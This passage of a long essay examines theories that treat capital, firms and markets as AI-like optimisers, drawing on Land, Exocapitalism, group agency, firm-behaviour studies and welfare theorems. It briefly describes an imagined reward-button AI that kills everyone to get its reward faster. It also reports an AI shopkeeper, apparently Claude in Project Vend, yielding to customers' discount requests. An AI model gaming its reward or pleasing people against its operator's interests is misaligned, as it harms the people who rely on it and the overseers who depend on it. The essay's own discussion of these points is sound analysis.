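Marek Poliks, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, and Roberto Alonso Trillo, an artist and theorist, agree with Land that capital is moving out of human hands but find his theory too excitable. The abstract of their lecture *Lift* summarises the central idea of their book *Exocapitalism* (2025) as the claim that capitalism "belongs to and is governed by itself". In *Lifted AF*, a review of the book in the magazine e-flux, Wark (2026) quotes their description of capital as "an algorithmic germ". In their account, people can carry it, but so could bacteria or computer chips, just as long division gives the same answer on paper and in a calculator. It can also lie dormant until there is enough energy and computing power to run it.

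The algorithm is arbitrage, buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Poliks and Alonso Trillo therefore argue that value comes from price differences between markets, not from labour as Marx thought. Their main evidence is a tendency they call "lift", in which companies try to shed fixed costs, physical goods and employees. A hotel company, for example, can stop running hotels and become a brand with a booking system, while other companies employ the cleaners. They describe IKEA as now less a furniture maker than a brand with a logistics and data business, and Boeing has tried to outsource as much of its manufacturing as it can, with mixed results.

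They call people's attempts to hold on "drag" and argue that these attempts feed the process. Food stamps, for example, turn hunger into a stream of small payments, each an opportunity for a financial firm. In *The Last Mile*, Abril (2026) examines delivery work in Berlin, where South Asian students cycle through the night on rented accounts, with several subcontractors between them and the platform whose parcels they carry.

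Poliks and Alonso Trillo think capital is indifferent rather than hostile, and that its host has changed from the human being to the computer. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher had lamented that people could not imagine a way out of capitalism. Wark reports that Poliks and Alonso Trillo reverse this idea, arguing that capital is now escaping from people, who have meanwhile put it in charge of much of what they need to live.

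Wark admires *Exocapitalism* but rejects much of it. One objection is that capital tends to look like the only actor in history when workers' movements are weak. *Anti-Oedipus* followed the failed revolts of 1968, Land wrote in the wake of Margaret Thatcher, and *Exocapitalism* appeared during what Wark calls the neofascist turn. This may explain why people find such theories attractive, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. Wark's objection about software is stronger, because it took many programmers many hours to write the systems that let companies "lift". Wark also objects that the book calls a garment factory feudal when it is describing ordinary capitalism.

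Another problem with the hotel example is that whoever buys the company's buildings takes on their fixed costs, and the sheets still need changing every morning. A firm can achieve lift by passing its costs to another firm, but the economy as a whole has no one else to pass them to. The evidence for lift is therefore good evidence about certain companies but little evidence about capital as a whole.

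### Capital in the language of reinforcement learning

Carissimo and Korecki draw on both Marx and Land, and treat capital as quantified value plus whatever tries to maximise it. Their contribution is to specify its parts, including an agent that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward.

The history, h, is the record of everything seen and done so far. An agent is a rule that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Rewards are whole multiples of a smallest unit of capital, such as a cent, and the capital accumulated by time t is the sum of all rewards up to then.

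Carissimo and Korecki add ten propositions to this frame, and their argument rests mainly on four of them. Each unit of capital makes some observations and actions possible. A person with $5 can buy a coffee, while a company with $500 million can survey a lithium deposit and then buy the mine. Actions can also generate new units, which make further actions possible. Units can be grouped into blocks, each controlled by an agent such as a person, a firm, a nation or an AI system. Finally, each agent's goal is to enlarge the block it controls.

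They write that goal as the sum, over all future periods t, of γ^t × r_t, where r_t is the block's reward in period t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a forest would bring in $10 million a year indefinitely, starting now, or $50 million today if the owner cut it all down. With γ = 0.9, the yearly income is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = $100 million, so the owner keeps the forest. With γ = 0.5, it is worth $20 million, so the owner cuts the forest down. Both owners are maximising capital, so the claim that "capital wants to grow" is not enough to predict whether the forest will be cut down.

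Carissimo and Korecki distinguish quantitative decision processes, such as a trading program that works from numbers alone, from qualitative ones, such as a family firm owner's refusal to make weapons whatever the return. They claim that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that quantitative processes govern it. In principle, someone could measure that extent, for example by calculating the share of loans or stock trades that software decides without a person. They also say that nobody should read intent into what such a system produces, which puts their view some distance from Land's.

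The model is weaker on capital as a whole, because it gives each block of capital its own goal. Two airlines that each try to enlarge their own capital can end up in a price war that shrinks both, so these separate goals don't imply that the total grows, let alone that anything is trying to make it grow. Carissimo and Korecki also concede that a maximum is not well defined when the available actions keep changing. They offer the model as a template, which makes no predictions until others fill it in.

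### A simulated economy with equal shares

*Does Capital Dream of Artificial Labour?* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2025) uses a simulation to study what difference it makes that people can store capital but not labour, since an hour nobody works is lost.

Production follows the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

Y = M × C^β × L^(1−β)

Y is output, C is the capital put in, L is the labour, and M is a multiplier, set to 1 throughout. β measures how much the process relies on capital. At β = 0.9, 10% more capital raises output by about 9%, and 10% more labour raises it by about 1%.

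Each simulation had between 4 and 1,024 agents and up to 256 production processes, with values of β between 0.1 and 0.9. Every agent started with 100 units of capital and 100 of labour. On each turn, an agent put either all its capital or all its labour into one process. Those who supplied capital shared βY, those who supplied labour shared the rest, and everyone received payment in units of capital. Each agent's labour then reset to 100, while its capital carried over.

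The agents chose by Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a score for every option. The agent usually picks the option with the highest score, sometimes tries one at random, and adjusts the score after seeing the reward. The agents had no model of one another. Korecki and Carissimo ran each combination of settings four times, for 5,000 turns each time.

Processes that relied more on capital produced more on average and attracted a smaller proportion of labourers. As the number of processes to choose from increased, the β of the most productive one approached the highest available. Korecki and Carissimo conclude that the ability to accumulate lets capital "direct, organize, and exploit" labour.

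### How much of the result was in the assumptions?

Most of it was, and a little algebra shows why. With M = 1, output per unit of labour is (C/L)^β. If there is as much capital as labour, this equals 1 whatever β is, so all processes do equally well. Once there is more capital than labour, a higher β always gives more output. Labour resets every turn and capital does not, so a successful process will sooner or later have more capital than labour. The formula alone gives these figures for a single process:

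| Capital | Labour | β | Output | To suppliers of capital | To labourers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 158 | 16 | 143 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 6,310 | 5,679 | 631 |

The labourers in the last row get only a tenth of the output, but they earn more than four times as much as those in the row above. In this model, labour follows capital because the pay is better. No agent can give another an order, and all start with the same amounts of both resources, so "exploit" is the paper's interpretation of the result.

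The simulation shows something the algebra leaves open, that simple learners can settle on the same processes without communicating. They had to do so because capital without labour produces nothing. But the measure of success gives near misses a higher score as the number of processes rises. It runs from 0, if the most productive process had the lowest β available, to 1, if it had the highest. With two processes the score can only be 0 or 1, but with 256, a group that settled on the tenth-highest β would still score about 0.96.

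Korecki and Carissimo varied the learning settings and the numbers of agents and processes, but not the accumulation rule. An obvious check would be to let capital wear out, or to let labour accumulate through training, and see how much of the effect remains.

The same assumption is a problem for their larger question, whether capital could one day do without living workers. For every β they used, the formula gives zero output when labour is zero, so something has to supply the labour. If robots supply it, owners can buy, store and multiply labour, and the difference between capital and labour that drove the result disappears. The simulation also assumes that the market buys everything at a price of 1. Korecki and Carissimo point out that this leaves out demand, which matters a good deal if the question is whether capital needs people. They add that four runs per setting are too few to establish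 statistical significance.

There is also a slip in the mathematics. Agents should care about the marginal product of each resource, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it. Differentiating the production formula gives:

- for capital, βM(L/C)^(1−β)
- for labour, (1−β)M(C/L)^β

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, swaps these two formulas. For example, with 400 units of capital, 100 of labour and β = 0.5, output is 200. The correct formula gives each unit of capital 0.25, or 100 in total, which is half the output, as β = 0.5 implies. The printed formula gives each unit 1, or 400 in total, which is twice the output.

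The slip does not affect the payout rule. Sharing βY among C units of capital gives each unit βY/C, which is the correct marginal product, and the same holds for labour. The agents learn from these payouts and never use the printed formulas. The paper's verbal claims, such as that capital moves to where it is scarce, also match the correct formulas.

### Has there been a runaway?

In 2013, the year he co-wrote a manifesto for left-wing accelerationism, Williams objected that capitalism had not produced what Land promised. He argued that thirty years of deregulation had produced "marginally improved consumer gadgetry", while politics and culture stood still and the great space programmes shrank. Deleuze and Guattari had already offered an explanation, which is that capitalism also restores what it dissolves. Ronald Reagan and Thatcher, for example, freed the markets while preaching Victorian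 family values. Williams adds that Land confuses speed with acceleration, because life under capitalism moves fast but always within the same rules, chiefly the rule to accumulate.

The part of the objection about gadgets is less convincing now, because private companies have since built AI systems that do a great deal of work only people could do in 2013, which is close to what Land said capital would produce. The rest of the objection has held up better, since the new systems mostly serve individual customers under ordinary contracts and states still make the laws.

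Land had offered an answer twenty years earlier. "Only proto-capitalism has ever been critiqued," he wrote in "Machinic Desire", meaning that nobody has yet seen capitalism fully developed. On this view, stagnation shows only how much governments, welfare systems and central banks are holding it back. He also held that a runaway process breaks with precedent, so slow growth in the past is no guide to the future. Both replies could be true, but they fit any outcome, because a defender can count faster growth as confirmation and blame slow growth on restraints. To make the claim testable, a defender would have to say in advance how much faster a less restrained economy should grow, and then compare places with heavy and light regulation.

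His reply to the left accelerationists, who wanted to keep the technology without the capitalism, has the same fault. Land answers that anything able to keep feeding acceleration will "by essence" be capital. By that definition, a communist state that automated faster than the United States would count as capital, so the claim that only capital accelerates history could never turn out false.

Fisher had known Land at Warwick and took him more seriously than most critics did. He argued that Land had dropped reterritorialization from Deleuze and Guattari, and with it their best insight. In Fisher's view, capitalism cannot eventually discard its human face, because it needs families, nations and familiar habits to contain the disruption it causes. Land would presumably reply that the human host is necessary only for a time, as the clay was. Their disagreement then becomes a practical one about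 which jobs still need people.

Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's collected essays, attacked the philosophy underlying Land's account. As Williams summarises the objection, if thought is just another material process, with nothing to distinguish good reasoning from any other process, then everything thinks to some degree and no belief is better justified than another. Land's own theory could then excite people but could not be correct. Land more or less accepts this when he writes that the process is itself the critique. But accepting it undermines his predictions, which are only of interest if they can be right or wrong.

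The Marxists Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff are critics of a different kind, because they think Land may be right about where capital is heading. Their book *Inhuman Power* (2019) argues that AI on its current course is capital's ultimate weapon, and that it could make human beings obsolete or keep them working for wages in some altered form. They criticize the left accelerationists for supposing that a new owner could simply put this machinery to better use. Unlike Land, they think people could prevent this outcome through a communist revolution.

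## Do firms behave like goal-directed machines?

Unlike capital as a whole, firms have accounts and board minutes, and there are millions of firms, so researchers can check whether a firm has goals of its own, what those goals are and how well it pursues them.

### Machines made of people

The comparison between companies and thinking machines is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, made it in his 1950 book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He worried about machines that follow instructions too literally, and illustrated the danger with a story in which a father wishes on a magic monkey's paw for a hundred pounds. A man from his son's employer arrives with that sum, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener said people run the same risk when they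 hand a decision to "machines of flesh and blood", such as government bureaus, armies and corporations. He thought it matters little that an organisation's members are human if it uses them only as cogs.

Wiener argues that an organisation such as a corporation can carry out an order to the letter and produce something that nobody who gave the order wanted. He does not claim that a corporation has a will. He calls the genie in the bottle a "figure of speech" for a corporation, and says the danger of machines lies in what people make of them. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* imagines machines conquering people by using them as organs, and Wiener tells readers not to take it too seriously.

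The science fiction writer Charles Stross went further in a 2010 blog post, "Invaders from Mars", describing corporations as "hive organisms" whose members put the hive's goals before their own. Those goals were growth, profit and avoiding pain in the form of lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in the share price. He concluded that people are living "in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) compared corporations to computers instead of aliens, calling them "very old, very slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) noted that the writer Ted Chiang had made a similar comparison. Stross argues that a company can replace its employees much as a body replaces its cells, and can even remove a chief executive who damages it. Companies may make cars, beer or insurance policies, but they all need revenue to survive. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence,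 meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Their standard example of a dangerous goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other aim. Stross thinks companies are already something like this, but he also says they have several agendas at once, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. This greatly weakens the comparison, since a system with several competing aims doesn't maximise any one of them.

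*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* begins with another imagined AI, which people reward by pressing a button. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and install something that presses the button faster. The essay suggests that profit is the equivalent of the button and that capitalism may have "gone feral". It presents this as a hasty provocation with "about a million caveats", but it doesn't mention that its argument moves from many firms to a single AI that decides to reshape the planet. Real firms often want opposite things from a government, as oil companies and solar panel makers do.

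The day after Stross's 2010 post, the economist Donald Boudreaux (2010) replied in *Open Letter to Charlie Stross* that the description fits governments better than companies. He argues that governments grow, rarely look past the next election and have killed tens of millions of their own citizens, and that nobody can take their business elsewhere. This is a fair complaint about Stross's choice of target, but it does not show that Stross was wrong about firms. Wiener had already grouped bureaus and armies with corporations. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, likewise classes companies with governments, churches and unions.

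### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed a more careful version of the idea, called group agency. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent needs representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The battery maker has a sales forecast, a five-year plan and officers who can sign contracts, so it seems to qualify. People who happen to be walking down a street do not qualify. List also excludes workers on strike, because acting together does not by itself create a new agent. A market has no board or plan of its own, so it would presumably fail the test as well.

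The obvious objection is that "the company wants" is short for "the managers want". *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces this objection to philosophers of the 1960s. In the paper's terms, they accepted that groups have "aggregated" agency, which is just the sum of their members' agency, but not "conglomerated" agency, which would belong to the group itself.

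Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, replies with a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the battery maker has three directors, who agree that they should build a second production line if demand will grow and the new machines will work, and not otherwise. They hold these views:

| Director | Will demand grow? | Will the machines work? | Build the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
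| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes only on whether to build the line, it rejects it, even though most directors think demand will grow and most think the machines will work. If it votes on those two conditions and accepts the conclusion that follows, it builds a line that two of the three directors oppose.

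In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do it if the danger is serious, the equipment effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company gives up the pay rise although none of its owners thinks it should.

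Few boards vote on all these questions at once, but Pettit points out that the same conflict can build up over time. The battery maker's board might tell its bank in March that demand will grow, and approve an engineer's report on the machines in June. By September it would have to build the line or contradict its own record. An organisation that must justify itself to banks, courts and shareholders has good reason to be consistent, so it will sometimes hold a position that most of its members reject.

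A sceptic can answer that directors will anticipate this. If A mainly wants to stop the line, A can pretend to doubt that demand will grow. That condition then fails by two votes to one, and the board does not build the line. To explain the decision, an observer needs to know what A privately wanted, and talk of the company's own beliefs adds nothing. This weakens Pettit's argument wherever members know each other's views, as they usually do on a board of three.

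Even when everyone votes honestly, the outcome depends entirely on the directors' votes and the rule for combining them. A company can therefore be independent of most of its members on a particular question while still depending on its members as a whole. Kuipers makes a similar point about Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He grants that this was office politics among senior managers, but compares it to the competition between signals that leads to a decision in a brain. He adds that independence comes in degrees, and that a tiny company is hardly distinguishable from its founders.

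List also argues that if the best explanations of a company's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it literally is one. His main evidence from economics is the theory of the firm, which treats a company as a rational maximiser of profit. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites the same theory while arguing that companies and AI systems could both have a kind of free will. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. However, his argument depends on how well the theory predicts what companies do.

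### Do firms maximise profit?

Some firms miss large and easy gains. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment with 17 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth, many of them in plants with poor records and disorganised stores of yarn. A consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at 14 plants, then gave them four months of free help. Six control plants got only the diagnosis. The consultants recommended 38 ordinary practices, such as writing down why a loom had stopped. In the first year, productivity in the plants that got help rose by 17% compared with the control plants, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that profits rose by roughly $300,000 a year per plant.

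Bloom and colleagues concluded that most of the owners had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. The owners had not been pursuing some other goal. Competition had not eliminated the firms, partly because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and partly because better-run rivals grew slowly, since owners were reluctant to let anyone but relatives manage a plant. These firms look like agents with a goal but poor information, and they were not very reliable optimisers.

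Large American retailers are less likely to miss out on profit through ignorance. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout records from 73 chains with more than 22,000 stores to estimate how strongly each store's customers reacted to prices, then calculated each store's most profitable prices. These reactions differed a great deal from place to place, but most chains charged nearly the same price for a product everywhere. By this calculation, the median chain was giving up about $16 million of profit a year. Some of that may be deliberate, because shoppers might resent a chain that charged more in one town than in the next, which the calculation leaves out. People in the industry also mentioned inertia as a reason.

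This contradicts economic theory less than it might seem to. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* notes that standard theory does not predict that companies pursue any given goal as well as possible. If they did, a customer could get the best nuclear power station that humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

A firm may also fail to maximise profit because the people running it are enriching themselves. The economist Paul Krugman made this objection in a reply to Stross that Futurismic also quotes. Krugman says greedy individuals caused the financial crisis of 2008 by exploiting companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG, often bringing the companies down in the process. If members can loot a firm, that weakens the comparison to a hive. But Krugman's examples are spectacular failures, and most firms pay their bills and earn some profit most of the time. Profit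 is therefore a fair first guess at what a company will pursue, though the company may not find every way of making it.

Firms also survive less well than the comparison with organisms suggests. Kuipers calls corporations "potentially immortal" and argues that Darwinian selection gives them a drive to survive. *The mortality of companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, examined the records of more than 25,000 companies publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly ten years, whatever their industry. A company that had lasted for decades was about as likely to disappear in the next year as a young one.

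With a constant risk and a half-life of ten years, about 7% of companies disappear each year, an eighth are left after 30 years and about 3% after 50. If companies learned to survive, or if selection left only the ones that were good at it, the risk should fall with age. Perhaps firms do improve, but their rivals improve just as fast. The study also counts a company as dead when another company buys it, which was the most common reason companies disappeared. The buyer usually keeps the factories and many of the staff, so the capital invested in a firm can long outlast the firm.

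### Does the law require it?

The claim that the law obliges companies to maximise returns to shareholders is mostly wrong in the United States, where it is most common. People who describe companies as runaway machines often make this claim.

Its usual source is *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan case. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and planned to spend the company's cash on expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In a passage that Kuipers quotes, the court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It ordered the company to pay out about $19 million but refused to block the expansion, saying that judges are not business experts.

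That restraint is now called the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors act in the company's best interests, and anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. A board that wants to raise wages or clean up a river can argue that this will help shareholders in the long run, and courts will seldom second-guess it. Kuipers's example is a company with a lot of coastal property, which could easily justify spending money on climate change.

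The duty to shareholders still matters in some situations. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the website Craigslist, who had tried to protect its culture at the expense of another shareholder, eBay. The judge said that people who set up a for-profit company must promote its value for the stockholders. Delaware courts have also held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, the board must get the best price it can. Outside such cases, directors have a lot of freedom. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the owners of a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for some kinds of contraception. The US Supreme Court's majority noted that many for-profit companies pursue aims besides profit with their owners' approval, and that corporate law allows it.

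Many boards put profit first because shareholders elect the directors, companies often pay managers partly in shares, and a low share price may attract a buyer who replaces the management. Kuipers is encouraged that the law leaves room for companies to behave better. But a legal duty to put profit first would have been easier to change than pressure from investors and rivals, because a legislature could repeal it.

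### Can a firm think better than its best employee?

Calling companies AIs also suggests that they are cleverer than people, and in some ways they are. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Stross points out that a Boeing 787 has about six million parts and that no single engineer could design one. He thinks Boeing has no mind but does have a process for designing airliners that doesn't rely on any one person. AISafety.info relates this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster than people, systems that think better, and systems that combine many minds. Companies come closest to the last kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than any existing group.

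Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI is limited because some work can't be divided among people. Thousands of people can share the work of designing an airliner, but they can't split up a game of Go. A company the size of Microsoft could have hired very strong players for a Go tournament in 2010, but together they would not have played much better than the best of them alone. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves online. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

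Adding people to a firm improves its plans less and less. Suppose everyone in a firm proposes a plan, the plans score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the firm always picks the best. The best plan will score about 115 on average with 10 people, 125 with 100, and 132 with 1,000. Even these figures are too high, because they assume that the boss can tell which plan is best and that people's ideas are unrelated, when colleagues tend to have read the same reports. *The UFAI among us*, an early forum post on companies as AIs, adds that companies are good at passing information down the hierarchy but bad at passing it up.

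Yudkowsky's other limits follow from the fact that a company consists of people:

- It cannot think faster than they do. A thousand people can check a thousand invoices at once, but they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.
- It cannot copy its best engineer or redesign her brain. Most companies do not even try the improvements open to them, such as internal markets in which staff bet on whether a project will finish on time.
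- Its members have lives of their own. If an executive arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would get much of the benefit and the executive would go to prison. Few employees would help a company do something that was bad for every person in it.

These are good reasons not to call a company a superintelligence, but weaker reasons to deny that it is an agent whose goals can conflict with other people's. Yudkowsky himself says that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, and they didn't need to be smarter than their best employees to do so.

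### What changes when software does the work

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. On that definition, a firm can acquire abilities that its staff lack by handing work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. List contrasts group agents, which cannot act unless some of their members do, with AI systems, which may need hardly any human input once running.

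How much this matters depends on how long an agent can work before a person has to step in. The research organisation METR measured this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. In early 2025, the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that took people about an hour, and that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models can complete much longer tasks.

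The limit on speed therefore weakens first. A program can work through a long chain of steps much faster than a person and does not stop at night. But the firm speeds up only as much as its slowest necessary step allows. If an agent drafts a contract in four minutes but the lawyer who must approve it takes three days, the firm saves little more than the time the drafting used to take.

Copying also becomes easy, since a company can run a thousand copies of one good agent. The copies share its faults as well as its skills, though. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came across this problem in 2025 in an experiment called Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts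 to almost anyone who asked, and lost money.

In a later stage of the experiment, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests to be lenient with customers as it refused. A manager trained much like its subordinate is likely to be lenient in the same situations. Fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more, so the shop improved partly through the kind of bureaucracy that Yudkowsky expects to slow a company down. A shop in one office is only a small test, and its early losses are weak evidence of what current models can do.

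The limit on quality of thought is harder to remove because somebody has to recognise a good idea. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. If AlphaGo had been advising a committee of Go professionals, they might well have overruled it. A board that approves an AI's plans only when it understands them still limits the company to ideas that people can judge. The board can remove that limit by trusting the AI's track record instead, but then it can no longer catch a bad plan in advance.

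AI agents let a company improve itself in a limited sense. It can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, though it could never replace a thousand clerks that quickly. Most companies rent their models from a few AI developers, so they can choose a new model but cannot design one. The developers are the exception, because they use their own models to help build the next ones.

Losing the limit that employees' consciences place on a firm may matter most. A clerk who refuses to falsify a safety report can stop a fraud or tell a newspaper about it. An AI agent might refuse too, but that depends on how its developer trained it and what its user tells it to do, and every copy is likely to respond the same way. Legal responsibility is a more durable limit. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being, so a court still has someone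 to punish, even if that person had no idea what the agents were doing.

AI agents won't necessarily give any one company a lasting lead, because rivals can rent the same models. But they do make it a competitive disadvantage to keep people involved. If one battery maker lets software approve its orders and another waits for a manager to read them, the first will deliver sooner. The second then has a reason to stop waiting, even if both would rather have a person check.

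## What markets optimise, and for whom

Nobody plans the world's use of tin the way a firm plans its next year, yet mines, smelters and canneries together use roughly the amount of tin there is. Defenders of markets see this as a good reason not to regard the economy as an alien machine, because people with their own purposes run every part of it and prices help coordinate those purposes.

### How prices replace a plan

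The classic version of this argument comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A cannery switches some of its products to glass without needing to know why tin costs more. Glassmakers then need more sand, and the adjustment spreads. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though only a handful of them know why. Hayek compares people who respond to prices in this way to an engineer watching a few dials.

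Hayek thought a central planner would struggle to copy this because so much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipping agent knows which steamer is leaving half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. A ministry that turns such facts into statistics has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that compares capitalism to an AI with slightly wrong goals, gives a Soviet example. In 1989 an American visitor could tell Soviet citizens' cars from tourists' cars because the citizens' cars had no windscreen wipers. Thieves stole the wipers, and replacements were hard to find. Soviet factories could make wiper blades, but the planners had neither the information nor the incentive to order enough.

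For Hayek, the goals in a market belong to the people in it, such as miners, canners and shoppers, and not to the market itself. Only those people know how much each goal matters to them. Hayek accepts that nobody designed the price system and that the people in it usually don't know why they have to do what they do. He still calls the system a "marvel" because it lets people use far more knowledge than any one mind could hold.

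### The first welfare theorem

Economists have also proved that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, a result called the first welfare theorem. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best things they can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand for every good. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

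To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann did not buy what she would get under it, so it must cost more than she has. What everyone else would get must cost at least as much as they have, or they could already have bought something better. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total, at current prices, than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of everything people own and firms produce, and firms are already producing whatever is worth most at those prices. So the economy cannot supply the new arrangement.

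The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Everything people care about has a price, so there are no externalities.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Nobody is large enough to move prices alone.
- People always have a use for a little more of something.

No real economy meets all four conditions. Hayek considered this kind of theory only a "useful preliminary", since it assumes that people already have the knowledge that prices are supposed to spread. His own argument is about real economies, but it is less precise than the theorem.

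Even where its conditions hold, the theorem does not specify who gets what. If one person owns all the food and everyone else starves, the outcome can still be Pareto efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. Under the second welfare theorem, which requires further conditions that rule out economies of scale, a government could reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. So whom an efficient market serves depends on who owns what at the start.

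### A planner who needs prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich reached a similar result from the opposite direction. In 1939 he published a method, now called linear programming, for getting the most out of limited resources. Suppose a planner has 100 units of electricity. A loaf of bread takes 2 units and is worth $4 to consumers, while a drinking glass takes 5 units and is worth $5. Bread yields $2 per unit of electricity and glasses yield $1, so the best plan is to bake 50 loaves, worth $200, and make no glasses.

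The calculation also gives electricity a price, although consumers in this example never buy any. One more unit would allow half a loaf more, so a unit is worth $2. Economists call this a shadow price. If the planner stops giving orders and instead charges $2 a unit, the bakery breaks even and the glassworks would lose $5 on every glass. Managers who care only about profit will close the glassworks and leave the electricity to the bakery, as the plan required.

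McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies this result to an economy in which people neither make nor manage anything. The amount of each good i left for consumers is

x_i = E_i + Σ_k z_k × (Out_ki − In_ki)

where E_i is the natural supply, z_k is the rate at which process k runs, and the bracket is how much of the good the process makes minus how much it uses up. The aim is to make Σ p_i × x_i as large as possible, where p_i is the price people will pay. Kantorovich's duality theorem then says that no small change can improve a plan if, and only if, there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. One central planner and a crowd of competing profit-seekers would therefore accept the same plans.

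McAllester argues that a fully automated economy should give people what their purchases show they want. The paper leaves open whether an automated system would keep to that objective as the economy changed. The theorem rules out only small improvements, so a much better plan might exist far from the current one.

Whichever form the economy takes, the prices p_i come from outside the calculation. The same method would work with weights chosen by a general who wanted tanks. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), points out that any planner needs such weights, for instance to decide how many towels to give up for one more nappy. In one book, Kantorovich avoided the choice by assuming that the proportions in which the economy should make things were already fixed, but someone has to choose those proportions. The essay's estimates of how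 long a computer would take to plan an economy date from 2012, but a faster computer would not solve this problem. Market prices supply a set of weights, but Shalizi objects that adopting them is as much a choice of values as anything a planner might do.

### Ninety loaves and ten

Suppose Ann has $90, Ben has $10, both want only bread, and there are 100 loaves. The price settles at $1 a loaf, because at that price their combined $100 buys all the bread. Ann gets 90 loaves and Ben gets 10. This is purchasing-power weighting, in which each person's wants count in proportion to what they can spend.

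Then a fund with $900 arrives, which wants bread only as an input, say to ferment into industrial alcohol.

| | Price of a loaf | Ann | Ben | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fund arrives | $1 | 90 | 10 | – |
| After | $10 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

The market works as it did before, and Ann and Ben are just as hungry, but most of the bread now goes to someone else. Whether people as a whole lose depends on facts that aren't in the table. Bakers might respond to the higher price by baking more, or Ann and Ben might own shares in the fund.

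In cases like this one, it is possible to say exactly what the market maximises. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, describe a result from 1959 about buyers with fixed budgets. For the original two buyers, the market finds the division that makes

90 × log(Ann's benefit) + 10 × log(Ben's benefit)

as large as possible. If every loaf did Ben a thousand times as much good, perhaps because he was starving, the logarithm would turn that into a constant added to the total, and the best division would still be 90 and 10. The budgets affect the outcome, but the urgency of Ben's need does not.

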